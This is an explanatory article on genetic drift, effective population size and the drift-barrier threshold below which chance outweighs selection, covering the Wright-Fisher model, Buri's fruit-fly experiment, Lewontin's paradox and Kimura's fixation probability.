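# Genetic drift, effective population size and the drift-barrier limit on selection

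## What is genetic drift?

Genetic drift is a change in how common an inherited variant is, caused by chance differences in who reproduces. Some individuals leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to the variant they carry, and this makes the variant more or less common. Biologists count drift among the main causes of evolutionary change, along with natural selection, mutation and migration. It occurs in every finite population and is fastest in small ones. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher and the American geneticist Sewall Wright worked out its mathematics in the 1920s and early 1930s.

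Drift matters to the theory of selection because both change how common a genetic variant is. A variant that helps its carriers tends to spread, but chance also moves its frequency up and down, and in a small enough population these random changes outweigh the effect of selection.

### The vocabulary

Suppose a flask holds ten bacteria. Five make a red pigment and five are white, because they carry different versions of a single gene. These versions are called alleles, or variants. Bacteria are haploid, meaning each cell carries one copy of each gene. An allele's frequency, p, is its share of all the copies of the gene in the population, so the red allele has a frequency of p = 0.5.

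Fitness is the expected contribution of an individual or variant to the next generation. If red cells leave on average 101 descendants for every 100 that white cells leave, the relative fitness w of red is 1.01. The selection coefficient s is the corresponding fractional advantage or disadvantage, s = w − 1 (Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen, 2024, *Population genetics*), which here is 0.01. An allele with s = 0 is neutral. New alleles arise by mutation, a change in the DNA sequence such as a copying error that switches on the pigment in a descendant of a white cell. An allele reaches fixation when it has replaced all the others, as when all ten cells are red. If the last red cell dies without descendants, the red allele is lost.

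Fitness is defined as an expected value, so a red cell with a one per cent advantage can still die childless. Philosophers of biology have argued over whether to call that drift or unlucky selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* sets out one influential answer, which distinguishes the two by process rather than result. Drawing balls from an urn blindfolded is drift, because colour makes no difference to which balls come out. Picking them by colour is selection, even if the picker makes mistakes. On this account the two processes can have identical outcomes, which is one reason biologists find them hard to tell apart in the wild.

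### The Wright-Fisher model

The standard model of drift treats reproduction as random sampling in a population of constant size N. Each of the N offspring receives a copy of the allele carried by one parent, drawn at random with replacement. The parents then all die and the offspring take their place. The model assumes that neither allele helps its carrier and that there is no mutation or migration.

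Each parent goes back into the pool after a draw, so some individuals reproduce several times and others never do. The chance that a given individual leaves no offspring is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 0.35 in a population of ten and about 0.37 in large populations. A new mutation starts in a single individual, so it has the same chance of being lost in its first generation. Even a 10 per cent advantage, far larger than is typical in nature, lowers that chance only to 0.33, according to the textbook chapter *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021).

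Now follow the frequency. Each draw is like the toss of a coin that comes up red with probability p, so the number k of red cells in the next generation has a binomial distribution:

P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

The mean of this distribution is Np and its variance is Np(1 − p). Dividing the mean by N and the variance by N² converts them from counts to frequencies. The expected frequency in the next generation is therefore still p, with variance p(1 − p)/N. Drift doesn't change the frequency in either direction on average, but its random changes tend to be larger when N is smaller.

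When p = 0.5, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and roughly the typical change in one generation) is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16, for N = 10, and 0.005 for N = 10,000. In the flask of ten, the next generation has exactly five red cells only about a quarter of the time, and about a third of the time it has three or fewer, or seven or more. In a flask of ten thousand, the red count falls between 4,950 and 5,050 about two-thirds of the time.

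These jumps accumulate because each generation starts from the numbers the previous one left. If red rises by luck from five cells to seven, the expected number in the next generation is seven, not five. Over the first t generations, as long as t is much smaller than N, the variance in red's frequency is about tp(1 − p)/N. A population twice as large therefore takes twice as long to drift the same distance.

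No real population breeds like this, but much of the mathematics still holds under different rules. In the Moran model, devised by the Australian statistician Patrick Moran, one random individual at a time is replaced by a copy of another, so generations overlap. Drift is twice as fast in this model, but Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues note that the key phenomena are similar.

### Loss, fixation and the decay of diversity

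Without mutation, a neutral allele is eventually either lost or fixed, meaning that every cell carries it. Once all the cells in a flask are the same colour, they stay that way. From any mixture, there is some chance that all N draws come up the same colour in a single generation. That chance is p^N + (1 − p)^N, which is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 2^(1 − N), or 1 in 512 for ten cells. A mixed flask of ten cells therefore has at least a 1 in 512 chance of becoming a single colour in each generation, and the probability that it stays mixed falls towards zero over many generations. In practice, fixation happens much sooner than this minimum implies, because the chance rises as the frequency drifts away from 0.5. When Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues simulated populations of ten that started with equal numbers of two alleles, every run reached fixation of one or the other. In the same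 time, some runs with N = 100 reached fixation, but none with larger populations did.

The chance that a neutral allele reaches fixation equals its starting frequency, p. This follows from symmetry. Far enough in the future, the whole population will descend from just one of the N individuals alive today. Each has the same chance, 1/N, of being that ancestor, so if M of them carry the allele, the ancestor carries it with probability M/N, which is p. The result also follows from the fact that the expected frequency never changes. The frequency eventually reaches either 1, with some probability u, or 0, so its expected final value is u. Since the expected frequency stays at p, u = p.

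A new neutral mutation therefore has a chance of 1/N of taking over, and nearly all such mutations disappear. Fisher calculated in 1922 that a neutral mutation in a very large population has only a 2 per cent chance of surviving a hundred generations, and that the survivors will by then number about 50 copies on average. Multiply the two figures and the expected number of copies is still one. (How an advantage changes the odds of fixation is a separate calculation.)

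The same lottery uses up diversity. Geneticists usually measure diversity by heterozygosity, H, the probability that two copies of a gene drawn at random from the population are different alleles. With two alleles it equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when they are equally common and 0 after fixation. To see how H changes, pick two offspring in the new generation. With probability 1/N they have the same parent, and then they are identical. With probability 1 − 1/N they have different parents, and then they differ with whatever probability two members of the old generation differed, namely H. Putting these together:

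H in the next generation = (1 − 1/N) × H

H after t generations = (1 − 1/N)^t × H at the start

Diversity falls by a constant fraction, 1/N, each generation, so it halves in about 0.69N generations. That is between six and seven generations for a population of ten bacteria, and nearly seven thousand for a population of ten thousand. These figures are averages over many populations, but in a single population diversity can rise for a while, for example when an allele's frequency falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

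Humans, like most animals, are diploid, meaning each individual carries two copies of most genes, so 2N replaces N in the formulas. For a million people with a generation time of 20 years, Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues calculate that drift would take about 28 million years to halve heterozygosity. Over that time, mutation can restore diversity. If each copy mutates to a new allele with a small probability μ per generation, gain and loss balance in a haploid population when H is close to 2Nμ/(1 + 2Nμ). Larger populations should therefore hold more variation if the mutation rate is the same.

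Drift reduces diversity within populations but increases the differences between them. If many isolated flasks start at p = 0.5, each eventually becomes a single colour, with about half red and half white.

### Buri's flies

In 1956 Peter Buri published an experiment that closely followed the Wright-Fisher model, using fruit flies with two alleles of an eye-colour gene, *bw* and *bw75*. Each of the three possible combinations gives a different eye colour, according to lecture slides from the University of Mainz (2013), so he could count alleles by looking at the flies. He set up 107 separate lines, each with eight males and eight females, and every founder carried one copy of each allele. For 19 generations, he randomly picked eight males and eight females from the offspring in each bottle to start the next one. A second series had 105 lines of the same size, for a total of 212, which matches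 the number of flasks given in the tutorial for evolved, a software package for teaching evolution.

Flies are diploid, so each bottle held 32 gene copies. Rogers (2024), in *How Drift Affects Heterozygosity*, compares the first series with the formula. Average heterozygosity within the bottles began at 0.5 and fell to about 0.2, while the differences between bottles grew. With 32 copies the formula gives 0.28 after nineteen generations, which is too high. With 18 copies it gives 0.18, and that curve fits the data much better. The best match for the second series is about 23 copies. The flies drifted as the model describes, but as fast as a smaller population would. Geneticists call 18 and 23 effective sizes, counted here in gene copies.

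Rogers chose the number 18 to fit the data, so it is not impressive that the curve passes near the points at generation 19. It is more impressive that this one number reproduces the course of the decline over all the generations. Rogers also matches the growing variance between bottles with 18, but this adds less support than it seems to. As long as the average frequency across all the bottles stays constant, any diversity lost within bottles must reappear as differences between them, so the second match largely follows from the first.

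A better check is to compare the whole distribution of allele frequencies across the lines. The evolved tutorial calculates this distribution with a 33-by-33 table, which has a row and a column for each possible count of an allele from 0 to 32. Each entry is the binomial probability of going from one count to another in one generation, so multiplying the distribution by the table gives the distribution a generation later. The lines all start with 16 copies, then spread out and accumulate at 0 and 32. The result looks similar to Buri's published figure.

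The theory also predicts how many lines should have fixed one allele. In the long run, the lines that still have both alleles are spread evenly over all frequencies between 0 and 1, and their heterozygosity averages one third. An overall average of 0.18 would then mean that a little over half of the 107 lines still had both alleles at generation 19. The rest would have reached fixation, about as many for *bw* as for *bw75*.

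### What Fisher and Wright disagreed about

Fisher and Wright agreed on what genetic drift is and, after some correspondence, on its rate, but they disagreed about whether it matters in nature. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth 2022) recounts that Fisher first put the rate of decay in a diploid population at 1/(4N) per generation. Wright got 1/(2N), and Fisher found his own mistake and published the correction in 1930. Fisher believed that most species number in the millions. In populations that large, drift is negligible even at the correct rate, and very weak selection limits variation more than chance does. Crow, in *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution*, summarizes Fisher's view that drift adds some calculable disorder but hardly alters the direction or pace of evolution, except in very small populations. Wright, drawing on his experience with animal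 breeding, thought of a species as many small, partly isolated groups. The first step of his shifting balance theory depends on drift, which can break up a fairly good combination of genes in one group, usually for the worse. Selection can then build a better combination that was previously out of reach, and migrants carry it to the other groups.

Field data did not settle the matter. Fisher and his colleague E. B. Ford chose the scarlet tiger moth because it lives in small populations, where their case against drift would be hardest to make. In 1947 they reported that allele frequencies swung too widely from year to year for drift to be responsible, and no more widely in small populations than in large ones. They concluded that selection was the cause. Wright replied the next year that ruling out drift would not prove selection, and that they had given no population sizes for the years with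 the significant swings. If numbers had crashed in those years, drift could have caused the swings. Maxime Lamotte made more progress in 1959 with a land snail whose shells vary in colour and banding. He compared many populations and found that the small ones differed from each other more than the large ones did, as expected from drift. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a test is possible only in special circumstances, with many populations of varying sizes that are easy to count.

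## What is effective population size, and why is it below the head count?

Effective population size (Ne) is the size of an idealised Wright-Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one. Census size (N) is the number of individuals present. In Buri's first series, N was 32 and Ne was 18, both counted in gene copies.

Sewall Wright introduced effective population size (Ne) in 1931. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of his early cases, a horse breed of nearly 700 animals with an effective size of only about two dozen, mainly because a few popular stallions sired most of the foals. *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* (Buffalo, 2021) reports that in surveys that follow populations over short periods, Ne averages about a tenth of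 the head count (N). In the Pacific oyster, Ne can be a millionth of N, because each female releases huge numbers of eggs and nearly all the larvae die.

### One population, several effective sizes

The speed of drift can be measured in more than one way. In an ideal haploid population of size N, two offspring have the same parent with probability 1/N, and an allele at frequency p changes in frequency with variance p(1 − p)/N over one generation. If you measure that probability in a real population and solve for N, you get the inbreeding effective size. If you use the variance instead, you get the variance effective size.

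The inbreeding and variance effective sizes agree when the population stays constant but can differ greatly when it doesn't. Suppose ten bacteria give rise to a generation of a thousand, each with a parent drawn at random from the ten. Two cells picked at random from the thousand have a one in ten chance of sharing a parent, so the inbreeding effective size is 10. But the frequency of red cells results from a thousand draws, so the variance effective size is 1,000. The new cells are close relatives, but the frequency of red cells has hardly changed. In general, as *The Ne /N ratio in applied conservation* (2024) explains, the inbreeding size reflects the parental generation and the variance size reflects the offspring generation.

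Effective size also depends on the time span considered. Neher (2013), in *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation*, notes that insects have evolved resistance to pesticides several times independently, sometimes through several mutations in quick succession. That requires an enormous supply of new mutations, so he infers that the fruit fly's short-term effective size is above a billion. The fly's genetic diversity, which built up over a much longer period, implies an effective size of about a million.

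### Crashes, uneven sexes and unequal parents

Begin with a population whose size fluctuates. Heterozygosity falls by a fraction 1/N each generation, and over a few generations these losses roughly add up. A constant population with the same total loss must therefore have a 1/Ne equal to the average of the 1/N values:

1/Ne = (1/t) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/Nₜ)

When a population's size changes between generations, Ne is the harmonic mean of the sizes, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. For three generations of 1,000, 1,000 and 10, it is 3/(0.001 + 0.001 + 0.1), or about 29, while the ordinary average is 670. The generation of 10 loses a tenth of the diversity, which returns through new mutations, not through population growth.

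In diploid species with two sexes, half of the gene copies in the offspring come from fathers and half from mothers, however few fathers there are. Take one copy from each of two offspring. A quarter of the time both came from males, and then they came from the same male with probability 1/Nm, where Nm is the number of breeding males. The same reasoning applies to the Nf females. So 1/Ne = 1/(4Nm) + 1/(4Nf), which rearranges to:

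Ne = 4NmNf / (Nm + Nf)

Ten males and ninety females give an Ne of 36, compared with 100 for fifty of each. With only one male, Ne stays below 4 no matter how many females there are. Six stallions shared equally among several hundred mares would give about 24, close to Wright's figure for the horses.

Parents can also differ in success for reasons other than sex. In a haploid population, let xᵢ be the probability that any given offspring comes from parent i, so that xᵢ is that parent's expected share of the next generation. Two offspring both come from parent i with probability xᵢ². Add this up over all the parents to get the probability that two offspring share a parent, which is 1/Ne:

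Ne = 1 / (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²)

If all parents have equal shares, Ne equals N. Suppose instead that three parents have 30 per cent each and the other 997 divide the remaining 10 per cent. The three large shares contribute 0.27 to the sum and the 997 small ones about 0.00001, so Ne is about 3.7. Removing the 997 would lower Ne only to 3. Economists use the same formula on market shares to count the effective number of firms in an industry.

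For a haploid population of constant size, another way to write this is Ne ≈ N/V, where V is the variance in the number of offspring per individual. In the Wright-Fisher model V is about 1. If every individual left exactly one descendant, V would be 0 and there would be no drift. Diploids can't escape drift this way, because chance still decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene gets passed on. For them Ne is roughly 4N/(V + 2). A breeder who takes exactly two offspring from every parent reduces V to 0 and can raise Ne to twice the head count, which is one of the few ways to make Ne larger than N.

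These formulas describe drift only when the differences between parents are not inherited. If three cells produce 90 per cent of the next generation because they happened to land near food, their descendants will have no better prospects than other cells' descendants. If the three produce the same share because they carry a gene for faster growth, their descendants will also grow faster, and the gene will spread by selection rather than drift.

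### Linked selection and genetic draft

An inherited advantage does add chance to the fate of other genes. Suppose a mutation that lets cells digest a new sugar arises in one of the red cells in the flask. Its descendants outgrow the rest, and soon every cell is red, although pigment made no difference to growth. If the mutation had arisen in a white cell, the flask would have turned white. Geneticists call the spread of the sugar mutation a selective sweep and say that the red allele hitchhiked.

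Harmful mutations have a similar effect, known as background selection. A neutral allele next to a harmful one tends to disappear with it. Only the copies with relatively few harmful neighbours leave descendants in the long run, and there are fewer of these than the head count suggests. Background selection and sweeps are the two main forms of linked selection, in which selection on one variant affects its neighbours on the same chromosome.

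Recombination, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, weakens both effects by separating neighbouring stretches of DNA. For background selection in sexual diploids, Buffalo uses the approximation Ne/N = e^(−U/L), where U is the number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation and L is the map length, the average number of exchange points along the genome. If U = 1, a species keeps 90 per cent of its effective size when L = 10 and 37 per cent when L = 1. Fruit flies provided early evidence for linked selection. In the late 1980s, geneticists found that the flies have less genetic variation where recombination is rare, and they ruled out a lower mutation rate as the cause (*Molecular Population Genetics*, 2017).

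In 2000 the American geneticist John Gillespie named the random changes that come from linked selection "genetic draft". Luck lasts longer under draft than under drift. In the Wright-Fisher model, the offspring of a lucky parent have only average prospects, but an allele that happens to be beside a beneficial mutation keeps its advantage for many generations. Neher notes that this amplifies the effect.

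Draft can also separate Ne from N. Trace two copies of a gene backwards in time. In each generation, there is a chance of 1/N that they meet in a common parent through ordinary drift, and a further chance S that a sweep brings them together. Leaving out background selection:

Ne = 1 / (1/N + S)

If S is 10⁻⁷, at the upper end of what Buffalo calculates for species that adapt as fast as fruit flies, a population of a million has an Ne of about 910,000, so sweeps hardly matter. A population of a billion has an Ne of 9.9 million, and a population of a trillion has 10 million. Once drift is negligible, adding more individuals has almost no effect on Ne.

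In populations that rarely or never have sex, Ne may keep growing with N, but very slowly. A lineage with an advantage s multiplies by about 1 + s each generation, so it needs roughly ln(N)/s generations to grow from one cell to N. If the population keeps adapting, the length of these takeovers determines how long ago the common ancestor lived, and Ne is roughly proportional to the logarithm of N. With s = 0.01, a takeover lasts about 1,400 generations among a million cells and 2,800 among a trillion, so a millionfold increase in N only doubles Ne. This argument is rough, and detailed models add corrections, but they agree that N has a weak influence on Ne.

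Neher objects to using Ne for such populations because the name suggests that they behave like small neutral ones. Neher and Shraiman (2011), in *Genetic Draft and Quasi-Neutrality in Large Facultatively Sexual Populations*, tested this with a simulation modelled on HIV inside a patient. They added neutral mutations to a population in which beneficial mutations arose continually and only a fraction of individuals exchanged genes in each generation. When exchange was rare, the neutral mutations that reached fixation did so orders of magnitude faster than drift would allow, and their fixation time rose only slowly with N.

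No single value of Ne reproduced all the results, so for rapidly adapting microbes Ne is at best a summary of one property at a time. A very fit genotype occasionally left so many recombinant offspring that the variance in offspring number was infinite, and the formula N/V then breaks down. Draft also made a larger share of alleles rare. Alleles at a given low frequency are about twice as numerous as alleles at double that frequency under drift, but about four times as numerous under draft. Neher and Shraiman found that real HIV sequences agree with the prediction for draft.

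### Estimating Ne from diversity

Geneticists can rarely measure drift directly in a large population, because the change per generation is smaller than the measurement error. Instead, they usually estimate Ne from neutral diversity. In a haploid population, two copies of a gene last shared an ancestor Ne generations ago on average. Mutations have since accumulated along both lines of descent at a rate μ per site per generation, so the two copies differ at a fraction 2Neμ of their neutral sites (4Neμ in diploids). If two bacteria of the same species differ at 2 per cent of neutral sites and μ is 10⁻⁹, then Ne is 0.02/(2 × 10⁻⁹), or ten million.

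Sites count as neutral if changing them seems to have no effect; these are often positions in a gene where a different DNA letter still specifies the same protein. *The Population-Genetic Environment* gives average diversities of about 0.10 for bacteria and other prokaryotes, 0.05 for single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), 0.03 for invertebrates, and generally less than 0.01 for vertebrates and land plants. Species with low diversity also tend to have higher mutation rates, so Ne varies more than diversity does. The chapter's estimates of Ne range from about 10⁴ in some vertebrates to about 10⁹ in some microbes.

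Lewin and Eyre‐Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, made such estimates for 120 species, using mutation rates measured directly by sequencing close relatives. The lowest was 12,500, for the green monkey, and the highest was 88.3 million, for the single-celled *Paramecium tetraurelia*. The median was 61,000 for mammals, 99,000 for birds, 8.5 million for fungi and 16 million for protists. These figures carry considerable error, partly because different ways of processing the same family's DNA can change the measured mutation rate, and therefore Ne, twofold. The estimates are also too low if some of the sites assumed to be neutral are under selection.

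These estimates are also long-term averages. Methods that follow allele frequencies over a few generations give much smaller numbers, with a median of 260 in one survey that Lewin and Eyre‐Walker cite. For the 17 species with both kinds of estimate, they found no significant correlation between the two. Part of the reason is that short-term methods often return an infinite value for large populations, and researchers tend not to publish these results. A short study also measures drift in one locality, whereas migrants mix the whole species over thousands of generations. Conservationists need the short-term figure to judge how quickly a population is losing diversity now. The long-term figure is more useful for judging how well selection has worked across a species' history, because selection becomes ineffective on fitness differences below roughly 1/Ne.

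*The Population-Genetic Environment* describes Ne as growing logarithmically with N, about doubling for each tenfold increase in N. That doubling is actually a power law, with Ne proportional to N^0.3, and it gives a much wider range of Ne than a logarithm does. The chapter assumes that N is about 10⁶ in the species with the lowest Ne and about 10²¹ in an average bacterium. Across that range, logarithmic growth would raise Ne by a factor of 3.5, while repeated doubling would raise it by a factor of about 33,000. Observed Ne ranges from 10⁴ to 10⁹, a factor of 100,000, so the doubling rule is roughly right across all of life and the logarithm is far off, though it may still hold within one asexual species. Ne seems to grow more slowly with N among eukaryotes. After allowing for shared ancestry, Lewin and Eyre‐Walker found that a tenfold larger head count goes with an Ne only 1.23 times as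 large, though their head counts were rough.

### Lewontin's paradox

In 1974 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that genetic diversity does not rise in proportion to the number of individuals. It would if Ne were close to N, or a fixed fraction of it, until populations were so large that almost any two copies of a gene differed. Under neutral theory, the protein data of the time implied that humans, mice, fruit flies and horseshoe crabs all had population sizes within a factor of about four of each other. Biologists call this mismatch Lewontin's paradox.

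DNA sequencing widened the measured range of diversity, but diversity still varies far less than head count. Buffalo compared 172 kinds of animal. Most have never been counted, so he estimated each species' head count by predicting its population density from its body size and multiplying that by the area of its range. The estimated head counts spanned twelve orders of magnitude, while diversity spanned three. After he allowed for shared ancestry, a tenfold larger population had only about 7 to 29 per cent more diversity. Some of his estimates are badly off, such as the one for the Eurasian lynx, which is about a hundred times too high, but errors of that size can't explain the gap.

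Several effects are real, but none is large enough to be the explanation on its own. Mutation rates may be lower in abundant species, but they vary only about tenfold among animals. High variance in reproductive success explains the oysters, but the average Ne/N is about 0.1, so its effect is too small in most species. Sampling a species in only one locality could miss diversity, but it could miss this much only if nearly all the diversity lay between local populations rather than within them, which surveys almost never find.

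Measurement error may explain some of the missing diversity. The standard method lines up short stretches of DNA against a reference genome and can miss sequences that differ too much from it. In *k-mer-based diversity scales with population size proxies more than nucleotide diversity*, Roberts and Josephs (2025) instead compared plants by their k-mers, short strings of DNA that can be counted without a reference. This measure of diversity rose more steeply with indicators of population size than the standard measure did, which makes the paradox smaller in plants but does not remove it.

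### Is linked selection enough?

Linked selection has been the main selectionist explanation for the gap between Ne and the head count since 1974, when the British biologists John Maynard Smith and John Haigh proposed hitchhiking as the cause. Sweeps can put a ceiling on Ne in large populations, but it is uncertain whether linked selection is strong enough to explain the gap.

In *Natural Selection Constrains Neutral Diversity across A Wide Range of Species* (2015), Russell Corbett-Detig, Daniel Hartl and Timothy Sackton estimated how much diversity linked selection had removed in 40 species. Selection had removed more in species with small bodies or large ranges, which tend to be numerous, and they argued that this could explain the paradox. But a later re-analysis found that the reductions were far too small to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude.

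Buffalo then made the test as favourable to linked selection as he could. He assumed that Ne would equal the head count without selection. He gave every species the rates of sweeps and harmful mutations estimated for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, where linked selection is unusually strong. He also included the relationship between map length and population size, since abundant species tend to have less recombination. Even so, the predicted diversity was far too high for species numbering between ten thousand and ten million, because selection removed only a moderate part of it. Above a trillion individuals, the predictions fell to the observed levels, but this would mean that fruit flies without linked selection would have several orders of magnitude more diversity than current estimates allow.

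Making selection ten times stronger did not help. It pushed diversity too low in the most abundant species, and it required selection in species of intermediate abundance to be ten times stronger than in fruit flies. Humans are in that intermediate range, but direct measurements show that linked selection is fairly weak in them. This is the most persuasive part of Buffalo's case, because the curve has the wrong shape and changing the strength of selection alone can't correct it.

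Later studies have found linked selection nearly everywhere, but have not found it to be much stronger than previously thought. Pedersen, Bergman and colleagues (2026), in *Ubiquitous impact of natural selection on nucleotide diversity in 178 species*, divided the genomes of 178 primate species into regions by recombination rate. Diversity was on average 40 per cent lower in the regions with the least recombination than in those with the most, and the difference was greater in species with a larger Ne. Their simulations reproduced this pattern only when they included linked selection. The comparison may understate the effect, because selection probably lowers diversity in the high-recombination regions too. Even so, a 40 per cent loss is less than a twofold difference, while the paradox involves factors of thousands or more.

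Buffalo's models left out some kinds of selection, including selection that changes direction with the seasons, so that the same alleles help in summer and harm in winter. In simulations of fruit flies, *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* (2026) found that this cuts Ne by about half. Rare sex could matter more in the species that have it. *Beyond recombination* (2025) argues that when sex is infrequent, a single selective event can reduce diversity across the whole genome. But many animals with low diversity for their numbers reproduce sexually every generation, so rare sex can't be the general explanation.

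Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *How can we resolve Lewontin's Paradox?*, agree that selection and hitchhiking must play a part but think they are probably insufficient. They suggest that past changes in population size have left many species with far less diversity than their present numbers would eventually support. Diversity recovers slowly in a large population, over a number of generations comparable to the population's size. For an insect with a billion breeding individuals and ten generations a year, that is on the order of a hundred million years.

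Long-term Ne is the harmonic mean of the population's size in each generation, so even rare crashes can lower it greatly. Suppose a population numbers a billion in 999 of every thousand generations and a thousand in the other. Its long-term Ne is about a million, roughly the figure for the fruit fly. Between crashes it would still produce new mutations at the rate of a population of a billion, which fits the rapid evolution of pesticide resistance.

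A suitable history of population crashes could account for almost any level of diversity, which weakens this explanation. Buffalo favours it partly because linked selection fails to explain the narrow range of diversity, but that failure is not direct evidence for crashes. He proposes reconstructing the histories of tens of species from their genomes to check whether crashes are more frequent or more severe in the abundant ones. The explanation requires this difference, because equally severe crashes in every species would lower diversity without narrowing its range.

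## How small must a fitness difference be for chance to outweigh it?

In a population of constant size, chance outweighs selection when the selection coefficient s is smaller than roughly 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size. The smallest advantage that makes much difference is therefore about 1 per cent when Ne is 100 and about one part in a million when Ne is a million.

### Where the threshold comes from

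If red cells have relative fitness 1 + s and frequency p, selection raises their frequency by about s·p(1 − p) per generation. This change is largest when the two colours are equally common and very small when either is rare. Drift adds a random change with variance p(1 − p)/Ne.

With s = 0.01 and p = 0.5, selection raises the frequency by 0.0025 per generation. Even in a flask of ten thousand, the typical random change is 0.005, twice as large. But selection pushes in the same direction every generation, while random changes partly cancel. After t generations, selection has moved the frequency by about s·p(1 − p)·t, and drift has typically moved it by √(p(1 − p)t/Ne). The two are equal when t = 1/(Ne·s²·p(1 − p)), which is four generations in the flask of ten thousand and 4,000 in a flask of ten. Drift turns the flask of ten a single colour after about 14 generations on average, long before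 selection could catch up.

The general threshold comes from comparing how long selection and drift take to act. Selection multiplies the ratio of red to white cells by 1 + s each generation, so it needs about 1/s generations to change that ratio substantially. Drift needs on the order of Ne generations to fix or eliminate a common allele. Selection therefore has time to matter only if 1/s is less than Ne, or equivalently, if s is greater than 1/Ne. An allele whose effect is well below 1/Ne, whether helpful or harmful, is effectively neutral.

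### Kimura's formula

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gave a general method for calculating how likely an allele is to take over. Let u(p) be the probability that an allele now at frequency p eventually reaches fixation. The frequency will be slightly different in the next generation, but the average of u over all the possible new frequencies must equal u(p). If the change has mean M and variance V, and both are small, this requires

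M·u′ + (V/2)·u″ = 0

where u′ is the slope of u and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Now put in M = s·p(1 − p) and V = p(1 − p)/Ne. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves u″ = −2Ne·s·u′. The slope therefore changes exponentially with p. Since u is 0 for a lost allele and 1 for a fixed one, the solution is:

u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Ne·s·p)) / (1 − e^(−2Ne·s))

A new mutant starts at frequency p = 1/N, where N is the census size. If Ne·s is well above 1 and s is small, its chance of fixation is about 2s·Ne/N. As s approaches zero, the chance approaches 1/N, the neutral value. If the mutant is harmful and Ne·|s| is well above 1, the chance is about 2|s|·(Ne/N)·e^(−2Ne·|s|), which falls exponentially as the population grows.

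In diploids, a new mutant starts at a frequency of 1/(2N), and each 2 in the formula becomes a 4 if every copy of the allele adds s to fitness. This halves the threshold for a given Ne. For a recessive mutant, which helps only individuals with two copies, Kimura found that the chance of fixation is about 1.1 × √(s/2N) when Ne = N and s is the advantage of having both copies. For s = 0.01 and N = 10,000, that is about 0.0008. If a single copy gave half the benefit, the chance would be 0.01. The recessive mutant is less likely to fix because nearly all its carriers have only one copy while it is rare, so it gives almost no advantage then.

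### What population size changes

The table applies the haploid formula to a single new mutant with Ne = N.

| N | Chance if neutral | Chance if s = +0.001 | Compared with neutral | Chance if s = −0.001 | Compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.1 times | 0.009 | 0.9 times |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0023 | 2.3 times | 0.00031 | 0.31 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 20 times | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 4 in 100 million times |

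The beneficial mutant is less likely to fix in the larger populations, because it starts as a smaller share of the total, but a neutral mutant's chance of fixation falls much faster. Larger populations also produce more mutants, in proportion to N, which exactly offsets the fall in the neutral chance. A mutant's chance of fixation relative to a neutral mutant's therefore also gives the relative rate at which mutations of its kind accumulate.

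Chance gradually becomes more important relative to selection as the fitness difference shrinks, so the exact threshold is a convention. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) places it at 1/(2Ne) for haploids, while other papers use 1/Ne. At 1/(2Ne), a beneficial mutant is 1.6 times as likely to fix as a neutral one, and an equally harmful mutant is 0.6 times as likely.

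*Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin, 2013) starts from a well-known relation between the fixation probabilities of a beneficial mutant and an equally harmful one. In the notation used here, the ratio of the first to the second is about e^(2Ne·s) when Ne = N. That ratio is 1.2 in the first row of the table, 7.4 in the second and nearly 500 million in the third. It rises smoothly with Ne·s, so there is no threshold at which selection begins to act. Models that assume a sharp threshold and rule out harmful fixations altogether can be badly wrong over long periods. McCandlish and colleagues point out that fitness in such models either gets stuck at a local peak or rises forever.

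How well selection works depends on the product Ne·s, so selection still acts on large fitness differences in a small population. With N = 100 and s = 0.1, Ne·s is 10, the same as with N = 10,000 and s = 0.001. In the smaller population, the beneficial mutant is 18 times as likely to fix as a neutral one, close to the 20 times in the table, and a mutant with s = −0.1 has almost no chance of fixing.

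Linked selection can raise the threshold far above 1/N. In Neher and Shraiman's simulations modelled on HIV, when gene exchange was rare, both beneficial and harmful mutations fixed with a probability only slightly different from 1/N, even for N·|s| up to 80. At N·s = 80, Kimura's formula with N in place of Ne gives a beneficial mutation about 160 times the fixation probability of a neutral one. The threshold depended strongly on how often individuals exchanged genes, and increasing N lowered it only slightly.

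### Why most beneficial mutants disappear

A mutant with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of fixation, however large the population. Fisher saw in 1922 that the carriers of a new mutation in a large population are so few that they can be studied in isolation from the rest, as Charlesworth explains. Let π be the chance that the mutant's line survives indefinitely. If each carrier leaves a random (Poisson) number of offspring with mean 1 + s, the line survives when at least one offspring founds a surviving line of its own, so

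π = 1 − e^(−(1 + s)π)

For small s, the solution is π ≈ 2s, which the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. If Ne is a tenth of N, as is common in nature, π falls to about 0.2s because luck plays a larger part in which individuals reproduce.

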